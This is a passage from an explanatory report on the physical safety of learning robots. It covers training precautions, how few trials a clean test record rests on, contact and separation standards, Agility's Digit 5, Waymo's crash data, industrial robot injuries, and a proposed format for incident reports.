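Mestres and colleagues trained their robots in simulators rather than on hardware, so all the falls and crashes during learning were simulated. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved toward it. They randomly varied properties such as friction and control delays so the policies wouldn't depend on exact values, then ran the finished policies on the real machines.

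In simulation, the walking humanoid's violations included dropping its body below 67 cm or tilting too far. The drone had to avoid obstacles and stay inside an arena. A standard learning algorithm earned more reward than the new method on the drone task but violated the limits more often. On hardware, the drone using the new method avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials, so these runs show that the policies can work on real machines but not how reliably.

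Learning in simulation is clearly the safest option if the simulator is good enough. Good simulators are easier to build for flying and walking than for much housework. Hu and colleagues note in their work on SLAC that sponges, marker stains and poured water are very hard to simulate accurately. Their simulator-trained policies succeeded in only 8 of 40 trials on the real Tiago, although a more accurate simulator might have done better.

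### Workspace limits, force cutoffs and resets

Many engineers rely on simpler precautions. A workspace limit keeps the arm within a region where it shouldn't hit the table or walls. A force cutoff stops the arm when a sensor detects too much resistance. An automatic reset puts the robot and the objects back in place after each attempt.

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote and tested the training programs for eight two-armed robots, each at its own station. Hard limits restricted the robots' positions and movements, and crossing one ended the attempt as a failure and triggered an automatic reset. A separate program judged whether each attempt had succeeded. To judge pin insertion, it used camera images, the gripper's height and estimates of force.

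The robots reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. Using eight robots instead of one reduced the time to learn the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. All three coding agents tested on a block-pushing task solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and movement were less predictable.

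The success rate allows up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that failed more than half of them could still reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues count retries because they want robots to recover from mistakes, which makes sense for a pin that misses its hole. But the success rate doesn't measure the damage that failed attempts can do. Each one is another chance to bend the pin, and a robot that drops a glass can't try again.

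Another common precaution is to have a person watch the robot and take over when it gets into trouble. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this person with a program called AutoSERL. It uses one recorded demonstration of the task:

1. At each step, the program compares the gripper's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time.
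2. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, the program moves it back to within 5 mm, unless this would mean going backward along the path.
3. If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program moves it to a preset recovery point and replays part of the demonstration.
4. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten corrections, the program stops intervening.

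AutoSERL was tested on Franka and UR5 robot arms. After eight minutes of learning to insert a USB plug, the robot succeeded in all 50 test runs. SERL, which had received 20 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 of 50. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as a method with a human supervisor. A person still had to label successful attempts during training.

These results cover success and training time, not the number of collisions. The demonstrated path avoids obstacles because the person who recorded it avoided them, so if someone later puts a mug on that path, the program could steer the arm into it. The protection also ends when the program stops intervening, although by then the robot has completed the task at least once with little help.

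### What each approach protects

The approaches protect different things, and most of them depend on someone identifying the danger beforehand.

| Approach | What it can protect during learning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious fallback or agreement between models | the robot and anything included in the cost | damage that adds nothing to the cost |
| SLAC's gentle movements | the robot and the surfaces in its simulator | objects the simulator doesn't contain |
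| ATACOM | anything described by an accurate limit | objects that nobody has modeled |
| Training only in simulation | the real robot and its surroundings | errors that appear when the policy runs on hardware |
| Workspace limit | anything outside the permitted region | everything inside it |
| Force cutoff | the robot and sturdy objects | objects that break below the cutoff |
| Guidance from a demonstration | obstacles that haven't moved since the recording | obstacles that have moved |

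A force cutoff high enough to let the robot open a stiff drawer could protect the arm's joints but still let the robot crush an egg. Some of these precautions could also protect people, but none of the results above measures how often or how hard a learning robot touched someone. A force cutoff reacts only after contact, which may be too late if the robot is holding a knife.

The trials mostly measured harm as impact energy, broken limits or unspecified violations. These measures don't show whether the robot scratched a table, cracked a cup or left something where it would fall later. Balaji and colleagues checked for damage in their trials on a real arm, but that robot had finished learning before the trials began.

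## Test counts, contact limits and safety standards

Most trials on physical robots have between ten and a few hundred runs. A household robot could do that many tasks in a few weeks, so even a perfect result does not rule out frequent damage.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot breaks something in a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance of n tasks in a row without damage is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

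(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the exact formula to three clean results and to a much longer hypothetical test.

| Result without a failure | Trials | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues' humanoid, stopping after it lost its communication link | 12 | 22% |
| Brunke and colleagues' arm, obeying its semantic rules | 40 | 7% |
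| Huang and colleagues' filtered arms, avoiding an obstacle | 240 | 1.2% |
| A hypothetical household test | 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, one robot would need 2,500 hours, or more than three months of nonstop testing. If it fails once, the total rises to about 47,000 trials.

A robot can also meet the requirement and still be likely to fail the test. One that fails on average once in 30,000 tasks is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a robot would have to fail only once in about 585,000 tasks.

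Small samples with some failures are just as uninformative. OopsieVerse's safer policy had 3 unsafe runs in 20, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 3.2% to 37.9% for the true rate of unsafe runs. Three or more unsafe runs would occur only 2.5% of the time if that rate were 3.2%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 37.9%.

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) shows why a high success rate may not be enough. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes in a home would probably be harmless, such as a missed grasp. But if one mistake in 1,000 broke something, the household would lose an object every ten days.

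Reducing the 100 daily mistakes to one a year would require a rate of one mistake in 3.65 million movements. Proving this takes about 11 million movements without a mistake, which is three years of work for one robot or 11 days for 100 robots. A large fleet makes the test practical, but testing 100 robots in identical kitchens would provide little evidence about other kitchens. The result also applies only to the software tested. If the company retrains the policy every month, it has to restart the count each time or show that the change doesn't affect safety.

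### Combining simulation with a small real sample

It is easy to run many tests in simulation, but the simulator may be inaccurate. In Rasouli and colleagues' tests, π0's successful runs involved collisions far more often in simulation than on a real arm, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

A tester can correct for such errors by repeating some of the simulated runs on the real robot, with every object in the same place:

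estimated real rate = rate in all simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired runs

A result is 1 if the robot causes damage and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the robot causes damage in 6% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester also sets up 100 arrangements for real, and the robot causes damage in 9 of them, compared with 7 of the same 100 in simulation. The estimated real damage rate is 6% + (9 − 7)/100 = 8%.

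The benefit depends on whether the simulated robot fails in the same arrangements as the real one. If their results differ in 4 of the 100 arrangements, the standard error of the estimate is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the real trials alone. The tester would need about 200 real trials to get the same precision without a simulator. If the results differ in 10 arrangements, the standard error rises to 3.2 points, so the estimate is less precise than one from the real trials alone and the tester would do better without the simulator.

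This method can't show that a failure is extremely rare. Even if the results matched in all 100 arrangements, up to about 3% of the real robot's runs could still cause damage that the simulator misses, and running more simulations would not lower that figure.

### Searching for failures

A tester can also look for failures deliberately. In the RedVLA tests, ten trials per task were enough to show that real robot arms usually grabbed a knife left on the target object or knocked over cups in the way.

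Such a search shows that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen in a home. To estimate the rate, the tester has to know how common the arrangement is. If a knife lies on the target in 1 out of 1,000 household tasks, and the robot grabs the knife in 80% of those, this arrangement alone would cause an average of 8 failures per 10,000 tasks. A tester using random household scenes would need an average of 1,250 tasks to see the first one.

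The tester can also check a repair with few trials. After retraining, 60 trials with the knife in place and no grabs would show that the robot grabs it less than 5% of the time. The knife would then cause at most 0.5 failures per 10,000 tasks.

However, this gives no information about the other 999 tasks out of 1,000. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed, and testers rarely know whether it would have. They can check by running the search on a policy with known faults and counting how many it finds.

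### A simple controller that can overrule the policy

Nobody can currently prove much about a VLA model with billions of parameters, but engineers can prove properties of a small separate program that takes over when the model proposes a dangerous motion. Mitsch and colleagues did this for a wheeled robot's stopping rule, and their proof holds regardless of how the robot chooses its route.

Testing the policy and the controller separately can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous motion in at most one of every 1,000 tasks, and the controller misses at most one in 1,000 of those motions. If these failures are independent, the robot causes damage in at most one of every million tasks. Confirming that rate by testing the whole robot would take about 3 million tasks without damage. Testing the two parts separately takes about 3,000 trials each without a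 failure, though the overall confidence is slightly lower.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. If the policy and the controller use the same camera and it can't detect a glass, both will fail at the same moment.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* lists ISO 13849 among the standards relevant to Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid. The standard grades safety controls by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which engineers calculate from the design and the reliability of its parts. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A fleet of 500 robots working 2,000 hours a year each would have at most about one such failure a year. Proving this through operation alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

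A safety system can create a hazard of its own, as one did in Digit. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall over if communication with that controller failed. A later version has a dedicated safety computer on board, which can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, and which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. The proofs support this same architecture, though Agility's account doesn't include a formal proof.

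### Keeping people at a distance

Standards limit harm to people in two main ways: they keep the robot far enough away to stop in time, or they limit the force of any contact. The usual formula for the protective separation distance is

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches forward before the sensors detect it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

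Ding and colleagues' humanoid needed up to 1.1 s to detect a person and stop. The first column of figures is for a hypothetical similar robot that walks at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes for 0.8 s. The second is for the same robot walking at half the speed and braking equally hard. People approach at 1.6 m/s in both cases.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
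|---|---|---|
| Person's approach (Sₕ) | 1.76 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's movement before braking (Sᵣ) | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Braking (Sₛ) | 0.40 m | 0.10 m |
| Reaching arm (C) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Measurement errors (Z) | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 2.81 m | 1.72 m |

Slowing down shortens the required separation by more than a meter, mostly because the person has less time to approach. The reduction might be smaller for a legged robot, which may have to finish its step before it can stop. But even 1.72 m is more space than many kitchens have, so a robot that relied on separation alone would often freeze.

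China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (*Beijing Daily*, 北京日报, 2026).

### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that hands someone a cup can't stay 1.72 m away. The alternative is to let it touch people but limit both the force and the pressure (force divided by contact area). The limits differ for different parts of the body.

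Suppose the limits for contact with a hand are 140 N of force and 200 N/cm² of pressure. A padded gripper pressing with 100 N over 5 cm² produces 20 N/cm² and meets both limits. A metal corner pressing with the same force over 0.4 cm² produces 250 N/cm², which exceeds the pressure limit even though the force is within its limit. A knife edge has an even smaller area, so a force limit would not be enough to prevent injury from a robot holding a knife.

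Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. In a collision, the energy of motion compresses the spring:

½ · μ · v² = F²/(2k), which gives v = F/√(μ · k)

Here v is the impact speed, F is the highest permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass μ combines the two colliding masses, with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot.

Suppose the maximum permitted force on a person's chest in a brief collision is 280 N, and the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the moving part of a robot's arm weighs 20 kg and the person's upper body weighs 40 kg, μ is 13.3 kg and the arm may move at up to 0.49 m/s. If a whole 70 kg humanoid walks into the person, μ rises to 25.5 kg and the limit falls to 0.35 m/s. On these assumptions, the Chinese speed limit would not keep the collision within the permitted force, so the robot would also need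 padding or a way to stop in time.

These limits don't protect household objects. OopsieVerse's simulated wineglass starts to take damage at a load of 15, which is roughly a force of 15 N in a straight impact. A robot that stayed just within the 280 N limit for contact with a person's chest could still destroy the glass.

### The current standards

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete installations, including their design, operation and maintenance, but excludes household products and places open to the public. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile base carrying a robot arm, a design many household robots use.

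ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066, gives separate guidance on industrial robots that share a workspace with people. According to The Robot Report, the new ISO 10218 incorporates this guidance. ISO/TS 15066 is still in force, but ISO has listed it for revision since June 2025. It doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO suggests that its safety principles may be useful for them.

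ISO 13482, the standard closest to household robots, covers service robots in personal and commercial use. The current edition dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft's requirements depend partly on the conditions under which robots and people touch.

Robots that need power to stay balanced will have a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The standard is still a committee draft, several stages from publication. It applies only to workplaces that restrict public access, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for other settings.

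| Document | Status | Does it cover homes? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2 | published in February 2025 | no |
| ISO/TS 15066 | in force, due for revision | no |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition in force, replacement in final approval | yes |
| ISO 25785-1 | committee draft | no |
| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | partly |

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, sets binding safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so it may not apply to a home humanoid if authorities treat the robot as such an appliance.

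*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards. It also found that key safety standards had not been adapted quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

### What Agility says about Digit 5, and what others have approved

Agility unveiled its newest humanoid, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026 and designed it to work without the physical barriers used with earlier models. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position".

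*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. This is sensible because the robot can't simply cut its power while standing. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples over, it can hit someone about 1.7 m away. A kneeling robot has less distance to fall and should be easier to keep stable.

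Sitting down takes time, however, and the robot may be holding something. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds, or about 23 kg. In a warehouse, it might be able to lower a plastic bin to the floor safely, but a home robot carrying soup would have to lower it without spilling any on a child or a dog. A promotional video can show the maneuver working without showing how often it fails.

Agility calls its goal for Digit 5 "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. Because this goal relies on distance, meeting it would not show that the robot can safely touch someone.

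The robot detects people with AI software running on an Nvidia computer. It also has protection that doesn't depend on its own sensors. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a handheld device from FORT Robotics that lets a person stop the robot immediately, along with systems that extend detection to the robot's surroundings. External sensors could detect a person behind a shelf, and they would help with the independence problem if they fail under different conditions from the robot's own cameras.

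The independent evidence is much narrower than the company's claims. A test laboratory recognized by the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, inspected an earlier Digit at an e-commerce customer's warehouse, and the robot passed. Pearl dates Agility's announcement of this result to November 2025. Such inspections cover mechanical, electric shock and interaction hazards.

Agility acknowledges that these evaluations apply to a specific site, but also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset". That overstates the result, because OSHA's recognition covers only the laboratory, which assessed only one installation. Shortly before the launch of Digit 5, Agility wrote that every humanoid it had deployed worked behind barriers, so the inspection is not evidence that a Digit can work safely without them.

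| Subject | What Agility says | What outsiders have established |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit | ready for real workplaces | passed an inspection at one customer site |
| Digit 5 near people | safe at a distance without barriers | no certificate named in the launch coverage |
| Experience | more than 65,000 hours of operation | earlier models had to work behind barriers |
| Work with Nvidia | a key part of the safety design | Nvidia offers help in preparing for certification |

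NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Agility was the first company to use parts of its robot safety system. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory helps partners prepare for third-party certification, but this preparation isn't itself certification. ISO 25785-1 isn't finished, so nobody can certify Digit 5 against it yet. An assessor could still evaluate the robot against other standards, and Agility has time to arrange this before deliveries start in 2027.

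Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports the 65,000-hour figure and notes that legged robots are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. If Digit had no dangerous failures in those hours, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate would be about one per 21,700 hours, 46 times the rate that performance level d allows. The bound would also be for older robots behind barriers, where a failure to detect a person may have had no consequences.

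Agility doesn't plan to put Digit in homes soon. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that robots will work in industry before they reach homes, and the company expects to need much stronger evidence of safety for home use. This seems right, since warehouse operators can train their workers and keep children out.

### Damage to property and learned behavior

Most of these standards are about injuries. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, which leaves out damage to property and pets. Under that definition, a broken vase matters only if the pieces could injure someone. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is also mainly about hazards to people, but it includes pets and property where appropriate. The EU Machinery Regulation has a similar provision, but neither document sets a maximum breakage rate, such as a number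 of broken glasses per 10,000 tasks.

The industrial standards do not cover some kinds of household harm. ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards from processing food, and the draft of ISO 25785-1 excludes specific hygiene requirements and dangerous loads such as acids. Other rules would therefore have to cover the risk of a robot spreading bacteria from raw chicken to a salad, even in an industrial kitchen.

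The rules on learned behavior apply mainly to software that performs a safety function. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, an independent body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This could apply to a network that detects people and stops the robot, but it is less clear whether a network that no longer learns after sale counts as self-evolving. A policy that decides where to put a bottle would not normally count as a safety function, so it could leave the bottle on the edge of a shelf without affecting the assessment.

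Agility is contributing to another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the use of AI in safety systems. The company wants the document to require measured performance, detection of AI failures, and monitoring after deployment that includes checks for gradual declines in a model's accuracy. These requirements would help most when the robot can detect its own errors.

China's new standards come closer to testing what a learned policy does with objects. According to *Beijing Daily*, a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm, and at least 85% of attempts with objects that deform or break easily. A companion standard specifies a common simulation platform so different companies can run the same tests.

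These minimum success rates don't limit damage, because missing an egg and crushing it both count as failures, although only crushing it is a side effect. A success rate measured over few attempts is also imprecise. A robot that succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts reaches exactly 85%, but its true failure rate could be as high as 38%.

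## What records of robots in use show

Driverless cars have the most detailed safety record of any robot that works among the public. In the US, their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven.

### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with a human benchmark, which estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusted the benchmark's injury crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

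In this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The table shows the main types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
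| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo published its method in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), but an independent check is more persuasive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the operators' reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

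Teoh and colleagues found no sign that Waymo's cars were hit from behind more often than human drivers, a possible risk for cars that brake readily. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, and other vehicles rear-ended them 13 times. They were rear-ended at a 40% lower rate than human drivers, though chance could explain the difference.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it could include companies that don't publish their mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. In sideswipes between vehicles headed in the same direction, the driverless car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars.

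These results are what one would expect from a planner that always leaves itself room to stop. They are good evidence that a machine with such a planner can work at scale without spending most of its time frozen. They don't isolate the effect of caution, because nobody has run the same cars with a less cautious planner, and the cars also never drive drunk or tired. A household robot has a harder job because it has to touch things.

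### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects the main objections from independent researchers. One is that Waymo controls the information it shares. The choice of benchmark matters. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. But Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still 55% below Teoh and colleagues' overall benchmark. This comparison is rough because the two sources cover different years and areas and count injuries differently.

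Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injure someone. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, The Argument's reply to Zipper, answers much of this objection by pointing out that airbags can deploy in an empty car, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes did.

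The benchmark also includes impaired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that partly addresses this problem. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims against Waymo were 88% lower than for all human drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. The study is also one of the few large field records of property damage by any robot.

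Two objections to relying on Waymo's record would apply equally to home robots. Remote staff sometimes help Waymo's cars, and outsiders don't know how often, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and their helpers. The company also updates its software frequently. According to Zipper, the engineer Phil Koopman suggested restarting the count after each major update.

The records don't show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Zipper's article notes that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. The Argument replies that these figures measure different things, since one death can involve several vehicles. Counted the same way as Waymo's, human-driven cars are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. Both sides agree that two crashes are too few to compare.

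A robot's involvement in a crash is also weak evidence that it caused the crash. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

### Failures that caution about speed didn't prevent

A car can behave dangerously without hitting anything, as Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*. One Waymo slowed at a flooded street and then drove into the water, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Reuters (2026) reported that the company recalled 3,791 cars over the fault. The car should have stayed out of the water, which requires recognizing that floodwater is dangerous. Household robots face the same kind of semantic hazard.

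Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was fully installed (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query...*). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents wouldn't appear in any crash rate.

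Stopping caused trouble too. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections. In 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car from another company, Cruise. Instead of staying still, the Cruise car pulled over to the curb, which is usually the cautious choice, but it dragged the pedestrian 20 feet and made the injury worse.

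Investigators are still examining a case that tests caution more directly. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car struck a 9-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in January 2026. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. Many drivers would take these as signs that a child might run into the road, whether or not one was visible.

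### Industrial robots

About 5 million industrial robots are in use worldwide, according to Rachman and colleagues, and most do a single repetitive job. Records of injuries involving these robots go back much further than those for driverless cars but are less complete.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in official records of workplace deaths. About 85% of the victims were men. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78%, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of these workers were doing maintenance on the robot at the time.

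*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that US employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

A robot that moved "under its own power" was not necessarily doing its normal production work. Fences usually keep people away during production, but a repair brings someone inside, where a movement that is harmless in an empty cell can kill. This matters for household robots because a home has no fence and somebody may always be within reach.

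These counts don't give a risk per hour, since nobody recorded how long people had worked near robots. They also leave out damaged goods and minor injuries.

### Robots in homes and public places

Robot vacuums have been in homes longer than other robots, and one of their best-known failures is a clear example of a side effect. In 2016, a Roomba in Arkansas started its scheduled nightly clean after a puppy had soiled a rug, and it spread the mess through the house. The robot was steering itself and doing the task it had been given. Its maker, iRobot, told The Guardian that it saw this kind of accident a lot, but there is no public count of how often it happened.

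Also in 2016, a security robot on autonomous patrol collided with a toddler at a California shopping center, the Los Angeles Times reported. The family said the robot knocked the child down and ran over the child's foot. Knightscope, the robot's maker, said the child ran into the robot. A log of the robot's position and speed could have shown which account was right.

*I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, June 2026) discusses a video of a Unitree G1 humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest. The robot's movements in the video don't show whether it was acting autonomously, under remote control or following a fixed routine. How to prevent such a kick depends on which it was, because an autonomous robot may have failed to detect the child, a remote operator may have been looking elsewhere, and a robot running a fixed routine may not have been checking for people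 at all.

Some sidewalk delivery robots drive themselves along the pavement and hand over to a remote operator at difficult crossings, so here too either the robot or the operator may be in control during a collision. Public collision records that state which one was are hard to find.

Documented cases of a home humanoid damaging property in 2026 are also hard to find. This is weak evidence that the robots are careful, because few are in homes so far and a company running a trial may settle a claim for a broken lamp privately. The number of cases could grow quickly as more robots ship. Rachman and colleagues cite a forecast of about 82,000 humanoid shipments for all uses in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

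### Why the record is thin

Most household damage is too minor for anyone to report. Around half of all road crashes go unreported, even though the law often requires a report, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's sensors capture far smaller events. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. No authority collects similar records of damage to household objects.

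Companies also seldom publish how much their robots are used. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other operators withheld their mileage. Suppose owners of one robot model report 50 broken objects and owners of another report 5. If the first model worked for 100,000 hours and the second for 1,000, the second has the worse record, with one report every 200 hours instead of every 2,000. But if the first model's owners reported only one breakage in ten, it also broke something every 200 hours.

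Success rates are easier to find, but they don't show what happened in the failures. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but its setting makes it more informative than a laboratory demonstration. Still, the percentage doesn't show whether the robot left a part in its tray when it failed or dropped it on somebody's foot. The robot could also have caused damage in runs counted as successes, as often happens in simulated tests.

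### What a useful incident report would contain

The federal crash reports are a good place to start, partly because their faults are well known. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from October 2026. A pickup truck's trailer hit a stationary Waymo in Atlanta, and the Waymo's passenger went to the hospital with alleged minor injuries. The description makes clear the sequence of events and that the car was driving itself. However, the public version hides the exact date and street names, and its only description of the damage is that the car "sustained damage".

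Operators write these descriptions themselves. Jang compared some of them with the coded fields in the same reports. At least 7.5% of the descriptions of injury crashes didn't mention the injury, and 17.9% of those for airbag crashes didn't mention the airbag. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the descriptions classified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 7 of those crashes. A report on a household robot should therefore rely on fixed fields, filled in from the robot's logs where possible.

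Teoh and colleagues recommend standard categories of damage, one record per crash, and mileage for each month, place and mode of operation. They also want reports to state who was in control immediately before impact, and to distinguish between remote driving and remote advice. Adapted to a home, a report might look like this invented example:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and software | emptying the dishwasher, version 4.2 |
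| Control at the time | autonomous, with remote advice 40 seconds earlier |
| Contact | left forearm hit a wineglass at 0.3 m/s |
| What the robot detected | the shelf but not the glass |
| Response | continued the task |
| Harm | one glass broken, nobody hurt |
| Discovery | owner found the pieces two hours later |
| Task result | counted as a success |
| Use of this model that month | 19,000 hours, 210,000 tasks |

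The entries on detection and response would help engineers decide whether to improve the robot's cameras, its planning or its safety filter. The entry on discovery is needed because the robot may not know that it broke anything, so owners need a simple way to report damage later. The last row lets readers calculate a rate of incidents instead of only reading individual accounts. A company could publish all of these fields without releasing video from inside anyone's home.
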